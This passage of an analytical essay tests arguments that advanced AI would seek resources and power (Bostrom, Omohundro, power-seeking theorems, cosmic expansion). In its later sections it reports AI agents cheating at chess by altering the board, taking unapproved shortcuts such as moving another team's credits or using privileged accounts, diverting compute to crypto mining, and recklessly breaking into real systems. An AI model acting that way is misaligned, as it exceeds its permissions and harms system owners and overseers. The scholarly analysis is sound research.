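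Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that Bostrom's definition hides an inference from the claim that money would help with many goals to the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, he writes, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that the amount matters too, since he very much hopes to be paid every month but does not seek to rule the world. To argue from convergence to catastrophe, a defender has to show that many agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity.

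Thorstad is right that these are separate claims, and Bostrom's use of "implying" gives little attention to the gap between them. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals but doubts how much it predicts, because ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing its goals. A gold mine, for instance, gives more power than a supercomputer for some purposes and less for others. Tarsney thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, who presumably do not have to choose between the gold mine and the supercomputer.

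### Goals that can be finished

Some goals can be completed. A robot built to win one game of chess has nothing left to do once its opponent resigns. Most human errands are similar, and someone who has posted a letter does not acquire more resources for posting it.

Bostrom replies with the example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After it has made them, there is still some chance that it miscounted or that one of them fails the specifications. It can keep acquiring resources and using them to check again. Each check is worth far less than the one before, but Bostrom says the agent will keep going as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

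Suppose the chance of an undetected mistake is one in a thousand after the first count, and each recount cuts it to a tenth. The agent's expected score, which is the probability that there are 32 good paperclips, rises from 0.999 to 0.9999, then to 0.99999, and never reaches 1. Now suppose each recount also lowers the expected score by 0.0001, perhaps because handling the paperclips might bend one. The first recount gains 0.0009, so it is worth doing. The second would gain only 0.00009, less than the 0.0001 it would lose, so the agent stops.

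Bostrom states this condition himself when he says that acquisition is unlimited only "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so". The example therefore shows that a small goal can lead an agent to acquire a lot, contrary to what people tend to assume, but not that it usually does. Counting 32 paperclips a thousand times takes very little matter or energy. The agent would need a great deal more only if larger machines could reduce its remaining doubts, such as a doubt about whether its own sensors were working.

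The example also depends on how the goal's author described success, because "make 32 paperclips" could mean either of two goals. An agent that gets a point for counting 32 paperclips once can finish, but an agent scored on the probability that the paperclips exist cannot.

### Costs and the shape of a goal

The claim that more resources allow better outcomes has an exact core, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out. Let $\Pi_1$ be the set of plans an agent can carry out now, and $\Pi_2$ a larger set that contains all of them and some new ones. If the old plans keep their value and remain available at no extra cost, then

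$$\sup_{\pi\in\Pi_2}V(\pi)\;\ge\;\sup_{\pi\in\Pi_1}V(\pi),$$

where $V(\pi)$ is the expected value of a plan and "sup" stands for the best that the agent can attain or approach. Extra options cannot make the best attainable result worse, because the agent can ignore them. But the sign is "greater than or equal to", so the result may be no better either. And the proviso about cost excludes most real acquisitions. Someone who inherits a castle has new options, and also a roof to repair.

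How much an agent acquires therefore depends on how quickly the benefit of resources falls off and on what they cost. Suppose $r$ units of resources let an agent achieve a fraction $1-e^{-r}$ of its goal, and each unit costs it $c$, measured on the same scale. Its net gain is

$$1-e^{-r}-cr.$$

A little more is worth having as long as the extra benefit per unit, $e^{-r}$, is greater than $c$, so the agent stops at

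$$r=\ln(1/c).$$

At a cost $c$ of 0.1, it stops at 2.3 units, with 90% of its goal achieved. If $c$ falls by a factor of 100,000, to 0.000001, it stops at 13.8 units, only six times as many.

If an agent's benefit is instead proportional to $r$, with each unit bringing a benefit of 1, then each unit brings a net gain of $1-c$, whether it is the tenth or the ten-billionth. The agent keeps acquiring resources as long as the benefit per unit exceeds the cost, and acquires none if the cost is higher.

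The table adds a goal that also has an upper limit but approaches it slowly.

| Benefit from $r$ units | Upper limit | Stops at, if a unit costs 0.1 | Stops at, if a unit costs 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1-e^{-r}$ | 1 | 2.3 units | 13.8 units |
| $r/(1+r)$ | 1 | 2.2 units | 999 units |
| $r$ | None | Never | Never |

When resources are expensive, an agent with either limited goal stops after acquiring about two units, and an observer could hardly tell the two goals apart. When resources are cheap, one goal leads to about seventy times as much acquisition as the other. An upper limit on a goal is therefore not enough to keep acquisition small, because the agent may need a great deal to get close to the limit. An agent's behaviour while resources are expensive is also a poor guide to what it will do once they become cheap. If resources cost nothing, an agent with either goal would never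 stop acquiring them, and Bostrom's paperclip agent is in that position.

If acquiring more resources has some downside, however small, an agent with a limited goal will stop at some point, though the word "drive" doesn't suggest this. *Instrumental Convergence*, another page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, links the wish for an undivided universe to "open-ended preferences that aren't fundamentally satiable". This claim is narrower than one about any goal, and better. Bostrom would answer that mature technology makes resources so easy to acquire that even limited goals could lead to enormous acquisitions. His argument depends on engineering and distances in space, and it could be right for some goals and wrong for others.

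Whether taking resources is worthwhile depends partly on what other people do. An owner who hires guards makes his property harder to steal, and one who offers fair terms makes theft less attractive by comparison. Shulman (2010) argues in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that an AI that might defeat humanity, but could not be confident of it, has less motive to fight as well as less chance of winning. Its motive depends on how much it expects to gain from conflict compared with cooperation.

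Suppose a machine can get 4 units for certain by trading, or fight for 10 and end up with nothing if it loses. If its benefit is proportional to the number of units it gets, it should fight when its chance of winning is above 40%. If its benefit is $1-e^{-r}$, where $r$ is the number of units, then 4 units already give it about 98% of the maximum benefit, so it should fight only when its chance of winning is above about 98%. An agent whose benefit levels off is easier to bargain with, as well as less acquisitive. But this holds only while people can put up some resistance, because both machines would fight an opponent who was certain to lose.

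### Goals that value restraint

Omohundro says his argument does not apply to "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off, but he considers them irrelevant to most real systems. If he counts every goal that favours using less as perverse, he dismisses restraint too quickly, since saving fuel or water is an ordinary goal that engineers routinely give machines.

However, a goal of restraint removes the reason to acquire resources only if it is about the agent's own conduct. An agent whose goal is to use as few resources as possible can achieve it by doing nothing. If the wording changes slightly, so that the goal is for the world to use as few resources as possible, the agent has a reason to take control of everyone else's resources, even if only to prevent their use. That could lead to domination on a very large scale.

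Kindness doesn't remove the reason to acquire resources either. The LessWrong Wiki cites the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that someone who wants to build a galaxy full of happy beings needs matter and energy, just as someone who wants paperclips does. Concern for others limits how an agent acquires resources more directly than how much it acquires. An agent that cared about people would probably refuse to rob them, but it might still want as much as it could get honestly. Marcuse's liberating mastery, which would relieve the suffering in nature itself, would also need a large amount of resources.

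Concern for others can also be too weak to stop an agent from harming them to get resources. Suppose the chess robot's function adds 1 for each game won and subtracts 1,000 for each person robbed. A robbery that pays for 5,000 more wins still adds 4,000 overall, so the robot should commit it. If the penalty were a million, the robot should still commit any robbery that paid for more than a million wins. Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for the general problem, in which an agent can achieve so much of some goal that this outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity. But if the function caps the total value of chess at 1 and subtracts 2 for each robbery, no robbery could be worth it. So the levelling-off that makes an agent acquire less can also keep its gains from outweighing the harm it does to others.

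Thorstad doubts that advanced systems would be so lopsided. Designers may not have to write goals as crude formulas, because language models already understand a good deal about morality. He mentions a chatbot that refused to consider infecting people with tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, which is some evidence that machines need not take every instruction literally. But a system can describe a moral reason accurately and still give it little weight when it acts, as orthogonality allows. Omohundro and Thorstad may disagree less about logic than about what goals engineers will give machines. In *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good*, Omohundro (2012) says the chess robot shows what systems with "simplistic goals" can do, which allows that a system with richer goals might behave differently.

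### Systems that do not maximise

The argument also assumes that a capable system will maximise expected utility. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro supported this with the example of a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Such a person could drive in circles for ever, using up time and energy without ending up better off by his own standards. According to the expected utility theorem, which goes back to von Neumann, an agent is vulnerable to losses of this kind unless it behaves as if it maximised expected utility. Omohundro expected that a machine able to redesign itself would find and remove such weaknesses before any competitor arrived to exploit them.

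In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh divide Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that a generic AI design could end up with these drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. They think he gives strong evidence for the weak claim but that the strong claim needs further assumptions. One is that being exploitable matters much in practice. People buy useless extended warranties, but they seldom lose money repeatedly to the same trick.

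Becoming a maximiser is also risky, because a maximiser will sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in what the function includes. An agent unsure of its own values might therefore decide not to become one. Agents might even agree to give up this kind of rationality in order to get along. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the pressure to maximise is strongest in a competitive environment, where someone is likely to exploit any weakness.

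They also point out that any sequence of decisions maximises some utility function if the function can be arbitrarily complicated. A hermit who gives away his possessions, for example, maximises a function that assigns a high value to giving things away. The theorem alone therefore does not imply that an agent will acquire resources. Omohundro must argue separately that the function is fairly simple and favours outcomes that take resources to produce.

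Humans seem to be a counterexample, since many reject high-powered careers. The Puritan John Cotton warned that learning and wit made people fitter to serve Satan. A reader of *AI prediction case study 5* replied that giving up something useful to get something you want for its own sake is no counterexample, because people who spend their savings on a trip to Tahiti haven't shown that they earn money for some other reason. This reply is fair in many cases. Someone who leaves a demanding job to have free evenings is also exchanging money for time, which Omohundro lists as a resource too. The reply works less well for a person who could easily have more money and more time but doesn't bother to get them.

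A system could also be built to accept any plan that is good enough. This weakens the prediction that it would keep acquiring resources, since it would have no general reason to look for a better plan. The system still wouldn't be safe, because it would have no reason to avoid acquiring resources either. If the first adequate plan it found was to seize a power station, it would do so.

A more basic objection comes from *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a blog post from REINS, a research project on responsible intelligent systems. A chess program searches only through the chess moves its programmers defined, and its goal has no meaning outside the game. On this view, extra computing power could not lead it to rob a bank, because robbing a bank is not among the moves it searches. The post allows that a system able to search through actions in the wider world might find harmful tactics,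 and gives the example of teaching chess to a military drone that can already kill.

Whether a system has a reason to acquire resources depends on which actions it can consider as well as on its goal. The objection is therefore a good one for ordinary chess software, but it doesn't apply to the kind of robot Omohundro describes, which can reason about plugs, money and the people who own them. His phrase "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" makes it understandable that readers confuse the two.

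Designers can decide how wide that range is and how closely a system approximates a maximiser. In *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, Omohundro (2013) says that designers will be motivated to create systems that act approximately rationally, and that military and economic pressures are driving the rapid development of autonomous systems. Maximisers might then become common because armies and companies compete, even if an agent can have a goal without being a maximiser.

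## What formal models and observed AI agents show

If rivalry between armies and companies does produce maximisers, it matters exactly what they take and when. Omohundro argued from the example of a chess robot, which a sceptic could say he picked to suit his conclusion. Several researchers have since tried to replace the example with theorems. More recently, others have given AI agents the chance to take something they had no right to, and counted how often the agents took it.

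### The region the agent does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into a finite number of regions, each of which is always in some state, as a field might be ploughed, fallow or paved. At every step the agent shares out its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. What it can do in a region depends on what it has sent there, and its actions may use up resources or yield new ones. When it stops, it scores the final state of each region separately and adds up the scores:

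$$U(s)=\sum_i U_i(s_i).$$

It chooses whichever plan leads to the highest total.

Now suppose that humans live in one region and the agent is indifferent to it, so the region's score is the same whatever happens there. The argument below is that we should not expect this indifference to make the agent leave the region alone.

1. Nothing that happens in the region changes the total directly, so the agent's only reason to act there is to get resources for use elsewhere.
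2. Suppose some course of action in the region pays for itself, as solar panels do. The agent gets back everything it put in, and something more.
3. Adding this to a best plan costs nothing, provided the plan was not already using the resources needed at the start. So at least one best plan includes it. The agent may take from the region, though it need not.
4. If the extra resources make possible a better result elsewhere than the agent could reach without them, every best plan takes something from the region.
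5. This still holds if the agent cares about the region a little. Let $\Delta$ be the most that the region's state can change its score, $u$ the best result elsewhere without the region's resources, and $u'$ a result it can reach with them. Every best plan takes from the region if

$$u'>u+\Delta.$$

With $u=100$ and $\Delta=5$, resources that raise the result to 106 are enough. If they raise it only to 103, the theorem doesn't settle the question, because the agent might lose more from the damage than it gains from the resources.

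"Taking" here only means gaining some new resource from the region at least once, so a beekeeper who removes one jar of honey is taking. To extend the argument from taking something to stripping a region bare, Benson-Tilsen and Soares add a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn any 0 or 1 to gain a unit of energy, but this permanently replaces the bit with a useless X. It can also use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1, or a 1 into a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

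Suppose an agent's own region reads 0000 and a region it is indifferent to reads 0110. The agent burns all four bits of the second region and spends the energy on the first, so its own region ends as 1111 and the other as XXXX, where X marks a burned bit. The pattern 0110 may have meant a great deal to whoever lived there, but any other four bits would have burned just as well. This is what Horkheimer and Adorno meant by nature as a mere substrate of domination.

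The inhabitants who wanted the pattern 0110 lose it even if the agent gives the second region some weight. Such an agent turns as many of the region's bits as it can into 1s and burns most of what is left.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an agent able to take resources from both the asteroids and the Earth will spare the Earth only if stripping it uses more resources than it yields. They are answering the common objection that a powerful machine would leave us alone because space holds far more energy. They put the yield at roughly $10^7$ joules of sunlight a day for each square metre of land, plus about $10^8$ joules of chemical energy in the living things on it. Burning everything that lives on a square metre would therefore release about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. Over time the agent would gain more from the sunlight, and the plants would mostly be an obstacle to collecting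 it.

The answer is reasonable but limited, because the model makes stripping a region look safer for the agent than it would be. The model's regions affect one another only through the agent's stock of resources, so smoke cannot drift from one to the next, and felling a forest in one cannot dry up a river in another. A real machine on Earth would share an atmosphere with whatever it burned, at least until it no longer needed one.

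In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) accepts the mathematics but argues that it was already obvious that an agent with no concern for humanity would treat it badly. He gives the example of coffee beans, whose welfare matters little to him and which he grinds to powder every morning. The claim that needs support is that builders will produce such agents. In the toy universe, the designers presumably set the weight on each region, and they could give the human region a large one. Resources would then flow into it from everywhere else.

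This objection defeats any claim that the theorem alone predicts catastrophe. But a large weight is a weaker safeguard than Thorstad suggests, because in this universe it gives the inhabitants more 1s, whether or not they want them. The designers also have to score the region correctly, so that 0110 counts for more than 1111. With that requirement added, the conditional claim still holds: a maximiser that scores a place wrongly, or not at all, will use it as material whenever doing so raises its total score.

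### Counting goals

The regions model is used to predict what an agent with a fixed goal will take. Omohundro wanted to make a claim about "almost all goals", which requires a way to count goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) provides one. Its agent moves among a finite set of states and collects a reward at each. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards compared with earlier ones.

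They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state, draw a random reward for every state, work out how well the agent could do from where it is, and average over all the draws:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the best total reward the agent can get starting from state $s$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for its current state, which the agent cannot influence. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

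In a small decision tree that illustrates this measure, the agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room and settle in one of two places.

```
start ─┬─ off
       └─ room ─┬─ stay at B
                └─ stay at C
```

If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that is switched off gets one such reward forever, which averages 1/2. In the room, it gets the larger of two, which averages 2/3, so it has more power there.

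To show that most goals favour the room, suppose the agent cares only about where it ends up. Then consider every way of assigning any three different rewards, say 0, 1 and 2, to the places it could end up.

| Reward for off | Reward for B | Reward for C | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Shut down |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Shut down |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | Enter the room |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | Enter the room |
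| 1 | 0 | 2 | Enter the room |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | Enter the room |

Four of the six possible rankings of "off", B and C favour entering the room. The proof takes each goal that makes shutting down best and exchanges the rewards of "off" and B, which makes entering the room best instead. Every goal that favours shutdown is therefore matched by one that favours the room, and the goals that rank C highest favour the room as well. With 999 places to settle instead of two, only one ranking in a thousand would favour shutting down. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man, where most reward functions give the player a reason to avoid the ghosts, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real scoring.

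"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that most goals favour keeping options open. The proof does not involve matter or energy. The paper only conjectures that agents would pile up resources "to the detriment of any other agents", and it says there is not yet a formal understanding of when power-seeking disempowers others.

Keeping options open can discourage an agent from consuming resources. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" suggests that an agent in a room with a vase will tend not to smash it straight away, because smashing it rules out every future with an intact vase. Similarly, an agent might hesitate to fell an ancient forest. But it would be protecting the forest only as an option, and would cut the trees down once it needed the timber for its goal.

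### How much the counting depends on the description

Thorstad replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that going there is the better choice under most goals.

A small change to the tree above is enough to do this. Splitting "off" into three states that differ only in the colour of a light, which the agent can choose, gives three ways of being off and two of being in the room. Three goals in five then favour shutdown, although the machine is just as switched off as before.

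Very likely, no real agent would care about the colour of the light, while it might care about many things in the world outside. But this is a claim about what agents value, and counting was attractive because it seemed to need no such claim.

He also objects that the count does not predict what a particular agent will do. An agent maximises the rewards it has, and rearranging them tells us about agents with different rewards. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. If the true moral values were shuffled among these four acts, one of the last three would usually come out best, but that is no reason to expect a decent person to harm her. Turner and colleagues concede part of the point, since designers usually try to specify a good reward, but they add that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage the wrong kind of power-seeking.

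The theorem supports an expectation for someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals. How far it applies to a trained system depends on how much the system's goals can differ from the ones its training was meant to produce, which is a question for engineers.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that we know nothing about what a superintelligent agent would want, and finds that much less follows from this than Bostrom thought. He imagines such an agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts, she is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, whatever the acts are, even if one of them is seizing the Earth's resources.

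The result is less odd given that Sia may care about anything, including what she does along the way. She may want to calculate the digits of $\pi$ and dislike stopping to rearrange humanity's atoms. The objection that a superintelligence would give up little by stopping already assumes something about her desires, because how much she gives up depends on what she wants.

Gallow finds some biases when Sia has three or more acts to choose from or makes a series of choices. She leans towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with a certain outcome is worth one random draw to her, while a gamble is worth an average of several. Averages cluster in the middle, so the certain act is more often the best and also more often the worst. In one of his examples, this moves the chances for three acts from a third each to about 38%, 33% and 29%. He also finds that Sia leans towards keeping her present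 desires and towards acts that give her more choices later, but not towards survival as such, better technology or resources.

This removes one support for the structural claim, the idea that we should expect an agent to acquire things even if we know nothing about its goals. It does not affect the argument about particular kinds of goal. Gallow assumes that we can't infer how much Sia likes one possible world from how much she likes any other. With ordinary goals we often can, because somebody who prefers ten paperclips to nine will probably prefer eleven to ten. Such goals are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, but they are the ones people have and try to build into machines. If a goal is better met the more stuff there is, the reason to acquire more doesn't depend on counting possible goals, so Gallow's result doesn't undermine it.

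### What more power is

Tarsney states the claim in terms of the gambles available to an agent. If a new position keeps all the agent's old options and adds more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the new position expands the agent's options in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Money, energy and computing power come close to doing this, though he admits that saying so requires considerable idealisation, since most real acquisitions close off some options.

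When positions differ in kind, as the gold mine and the supercomputer do, neither is simply more powerful, because which one is better depends on what the agent wants. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can veto any one outcome and gets an even chance of the other two. In the other, it can raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with any outcome but one is certain to get an outcome it likes with the veto, but has only a 4/5 chance with the boost. An agent that wants a single outcome has a 1/2 chance of getting it with the veto and a 3/5 chance with the boost.

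His most useful example for thinking about domination is a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if anyone asked for something else, the others would agree. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Power becomes rivalrous when people want different things and will not give way. So even an agent that wants as much power as possible need not want power over others, unless they stand in the way of its goals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about degree as Thorstad, using the example of nation-states, most of which seek power without obliterating their neighbours.

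These points narrow the claim without refuting it. They fit Leiss's account of resources better than the pizza example. When two people need the same river, more control over the water for one means less for the other from the start.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* raises a further doubt by arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. The paper is not about resources, but accumulating them on a large scale takes a long time. An agent that could drop its goal partway through without being irrational might also stop collecting the means to it, so the case for endless acquisition needs a separate reason to expect goals to last.

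### Agents with a chance to take something

The theorems concern perfect maximisers, whereas present AI agents are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Observing these agents can show whether trained systems acquire resources and what leads them to do so, but it cannot confirm or refute a theorem.

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) introduced a test called InstrumentalEval and reported cases in which a model told to make money set about copying itself. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) applies the test to successive stages in the training of a model called OLMo-3. It describes the test as having six parts, based on the classic list of convergent goals. A second model grades each response from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.5 counts as a case. Because the rate of cases depends partly on the grader, the paper also measures how often two graders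 agree.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) points out that experimenters usually measure a stand-in for power-seeking. One of its examples is closely relevant to Omohundro's argument. Researchers set AI agents to play chess against a very strong program, and the agents occasionally altered the board in their own favour, especially when told that they could not win by normal play. Cheating within a game is much less extreme than robbing a bank to pay for chess tutors, although both come from treating a rule as an obstacle.

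In the most careful experiment so far, *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service is about to slow down because its budget has run short. The agent can scale services back and ask for an extension, or it can move credits from another team without the required approval. In another, the agent must submit a computing job before a deadline, using either its own account or a more privileged one that nobody assigned to it.

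Each task came in eight versions. In some, the rules plainly forbade the shortcut, while in others they were vague or allowed it. Some versions raised the stakes, and one blocked the official route. Every model tried every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The researchers scored each run by checking what had changed in the system afterwards, so the scores didn't depend on how the model explained its actions.

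The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Google Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these runs, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 85%. Blocking the official route made the largest difference. It raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, or about 33 extra cases in the 210 runs of each version. Telling the agents that success was critical had no comparable effect.

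Acquisition was concentrated in two of the models, although all of them had the same goals, which suggests that training matters a great deal. We would expect a drive built into goal pursuit itself to appear more evenly. The concentration also supports Omohundro's qualifier "unless explicitly counteracted". Agents took resources more often when the other route was blocked and taking them was the only way to finish, which fits the conditional version of his claim quite well.

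But the experiment could hardly have detected accumulation, because the task ends once the budget gap is closed or the job is submitted. A model that moves another team's credits has taken what the task needed. Some of the shortcuts do not involve resources at all, and the paper says that its label describes an action, not its cause. To test whether an agent seeks more than it needs, researchers would have to leave the credits available after the task was done and see whether the agent took more.

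### Incidents outside the experiments

The case that looks most like the drive to acquire resources came from a training run. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by Alibaba developers on their agent ROME, describes how the agent diverted some of the computing power meant for its training to mining cryptocurrency. The developers learned of this from security alerts. Mining was neither part of the agent's tasks nor needed to complete them.

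Cryptocurrency is one of the most general resources a program can acquire, and nobody had told the agent to acquire any, so the case deserves to be taken seriously. But it is unclear what the agent would have used the money for. An agent trained on many accounts of hijacked servers being used for mining might start mining in imitation of them. Omohundro's explanation would be much more plausible if the agent had gone on to spend the money on its assigned tasks.

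*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) discusses four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though the company found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

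Recklessness and accumulation can do the same damage to the owner of the system, but a reckless agent ignores harm only on the way to a fixed target and stops when it gets there, while an accumulating agent keeps taking because more would be useful for whatever comes next. Anthropic's diagnosis is recklessness. This lends some support to Omohundro's remark that a goal-seeker need not care whom it hurts, but very little to his prediction that it will keep seeking more matter and energy. The support for the remark is also limited, because the models had been told that there was nobody to hurt.

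### Minsky's machine and the proof of 2026

Long before Omohundro's paper, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky suggested that a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, might take over the Earth. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's retelling, the machine consumes the planet to build supercomputers that can search for a proof more efficiently. Turner and colleagues add that it uses up everyone on the planet.

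In November 2026 an AI system did help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it did so without destroying the Earth. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* in the newsletter Understanding AI (November 2026). In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

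This case does not refute Minsky, because it differs from his in almost everything that his argument depends on. Alpöge guided the approach, at least until near the end. Claude was working on a piece of mathematics with a person, rather than trying to make a proof as probable as possible by any means, with the power to get more hardware for itself. The computers were there because companies had decided to spend money on data centres. And the goal would be complete once there was a correct proof.

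The proof counts against the story's assumption that the problem might need a planet's worth of computers. A machine with Minsky's goal could have finished long before it had any use for the oceans, but it could not have known this in advance. If it had thought there was a 10% chance that its existing computers would never find a proof, and that it could take more without losing anything it valued, it would have had a reason to start expanding on the first day, while it searched.

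It is also unclear whether a maximiser would have stopped when the proof was certified. Bostrom's paperclip agent keeps recounting because it can never be quite sure of the total, and a proof-seeking machine could likewise doubt the checking program or the computer running it. People also checked the real proof more than once, though within reason. The Lean community certified it after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein (November 2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported further checks, which also covered a much shorter version of 76,000 lines. Mathematicians eventually stop checking because they have other things to do, but a machine that valued only the truth of this one result would have no such reason to stop.

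## From one planet to the reachable universe

Minsky's machine consumed only one planet, but Bostrom expects a superintelligent singleton to send probes in every direction until it has taken over a large part of the observable universe. He thinks an extremely wide range of final goals would lead to this, mainly because expanding would require so few resources.

### A single initial cost

The argument depends on von Neumann probes, automatic spacecraft that would repair themselves and build copies of themselves from whatever material they found. The copies would fly on and do the same. Whoever launched the first probe would pay only for that one, since the later ones would be made of matter from other star systems.

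This changes the calculation for an agent whose progress toward its goal levels off as it gains resources. If each unit took separate effort, the agent would stop when getting the next one would set back its goal more than having it would help. But once the agent has launched its first probe, the copying brings in more resources without further effort from it. Suppose the agent has achieved 99.9% of its goal, and more matter would bring it ever closer to 100%. If the launch would set the goal back by clearly less than 0.1%, the agent should go ahead, and it would then have no reason to stop the copying.

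Probes can keep multiplying only if each one builds, on average, more than one working copy. If each builds two copies and 40% of them fail, every generation is 1.2 times as large as the one before, but if 60% fail, it is only 0.8 times as large and the probes die out. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) states the same condition and describes large self-copying probes as within immediate human capacities. That seems optimistic, as nobody has yet built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock.

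Bostrom's exceptions still apply to agents that lack cheap technology and agents whose rivals reached the resources first. No one has yet had cheap enough technology to exploit asteroids. An agent that only suspects it has rivals is harder to predict, and Bostrom admits that nobody fully understands the strategy involved.

### Caring only about home

Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would harvest the rest of the cosmos, because it could build computers there to work out better uses for the resources at home, and could put ever stronger defences around the planet.

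The case for building computers weakens with distance. An answer from a machine 1,000 light years away would arrive at least 2,000 years after the question was sent. A patient agent might accept that delay, but because the expansion of space is accelerating, a probe travelling at almost the speed of light could reach some galaxies from which no message would ever get home. Only galaxies within about half the maximum distance could report back. They occupy about an eighth of the reachable volume, so an agent that wanted only answers would have no reason to take the rest. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) discusses a limit of this kind.

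It might still want them for defence, to keep them from an enemy. But guards that far away would have to look after themselves for billions of years, and could become enemies themselves. *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, a forum post, argues that settling other stars would probably produce independent civilisations across the galaxy, and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on the dangers this would add. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Phil Torres, is less pessimistic. It calls his "Hobbesian picture" of colonised space largely flawed, but agrees that people should take risks of great suffering into account.

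Bostrom says that a singleton unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that would make rebellion easier. Self-copying probes seem to be one such technology, so an agent whose goals concern only its home planet would expand for safety only if it trusted its copies. A machine that could reproduce its goals exactly might have more reason to trust its copies than any government would have to trust the human settlers it sent out.

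### Impatient agents

An agent might also care less about the distant future. Suppose it discounts later benefits at a rate $\delta$ a year. A probe launched at time $t$ costs $c$ and brings a benefit $b$ after a journey of $T$ years, so its value today is

$$e^{-\delta t}\left(b\,e^{-\delta T}-c\right).$$

Whether this is positive does not depend on $t$. If launching a probe is worthwhile now, launching a similar one in a hundred million years will be too, because the agent discounts its cost as heavily as its benefit. Bostrom uses this to argue that discounting would never end expansion, "modulo a constant factor".

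That factor is $e^{-\delta T}$, and for long journeys it determines whether the trip is worthwhile. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a ten-year trip keeps 90% of its value, while a thousand-year trip keeps less than one part in 20,000. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so the factor for that trip has more than 10,000 zeros after the decimal point. An impatient agent could therefore spread from star to star but would have no reason to aim at another galaxy.

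Bostrom's conclusion still partly holds because the agent spends its own resources only once, on the first probe. If the nearest stars yield at least as much as that probe used, the agent loses nothing by letting the copies continue to places it doesn't care about. But it gains nothing either, so it could allow the wider expansion but has no reason to pursue it.

### Six hours of sunlight

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how humanity could send probes to every galaxy within reach. They wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens if intelligent life is at all likely. So they aimed to show that the project was possible, and did not expect anyone to carry it out in exactly this way.

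They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and to automate any task they can perform. An acorn weighing a gram can build a tree that makes more acorns, so they use a self-copying payload of 30 grams. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, the weight of a conservative design from 1980.

The energy would come from sunlight, captured by solar collectors made from material mined on Mercury. Machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use a tenth of the power to launch material off the planet. Five years later, that material would be in orbit as new solar collectors, beaming power back to Mercury to speed up the mining. The whole planet would be taken apart in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

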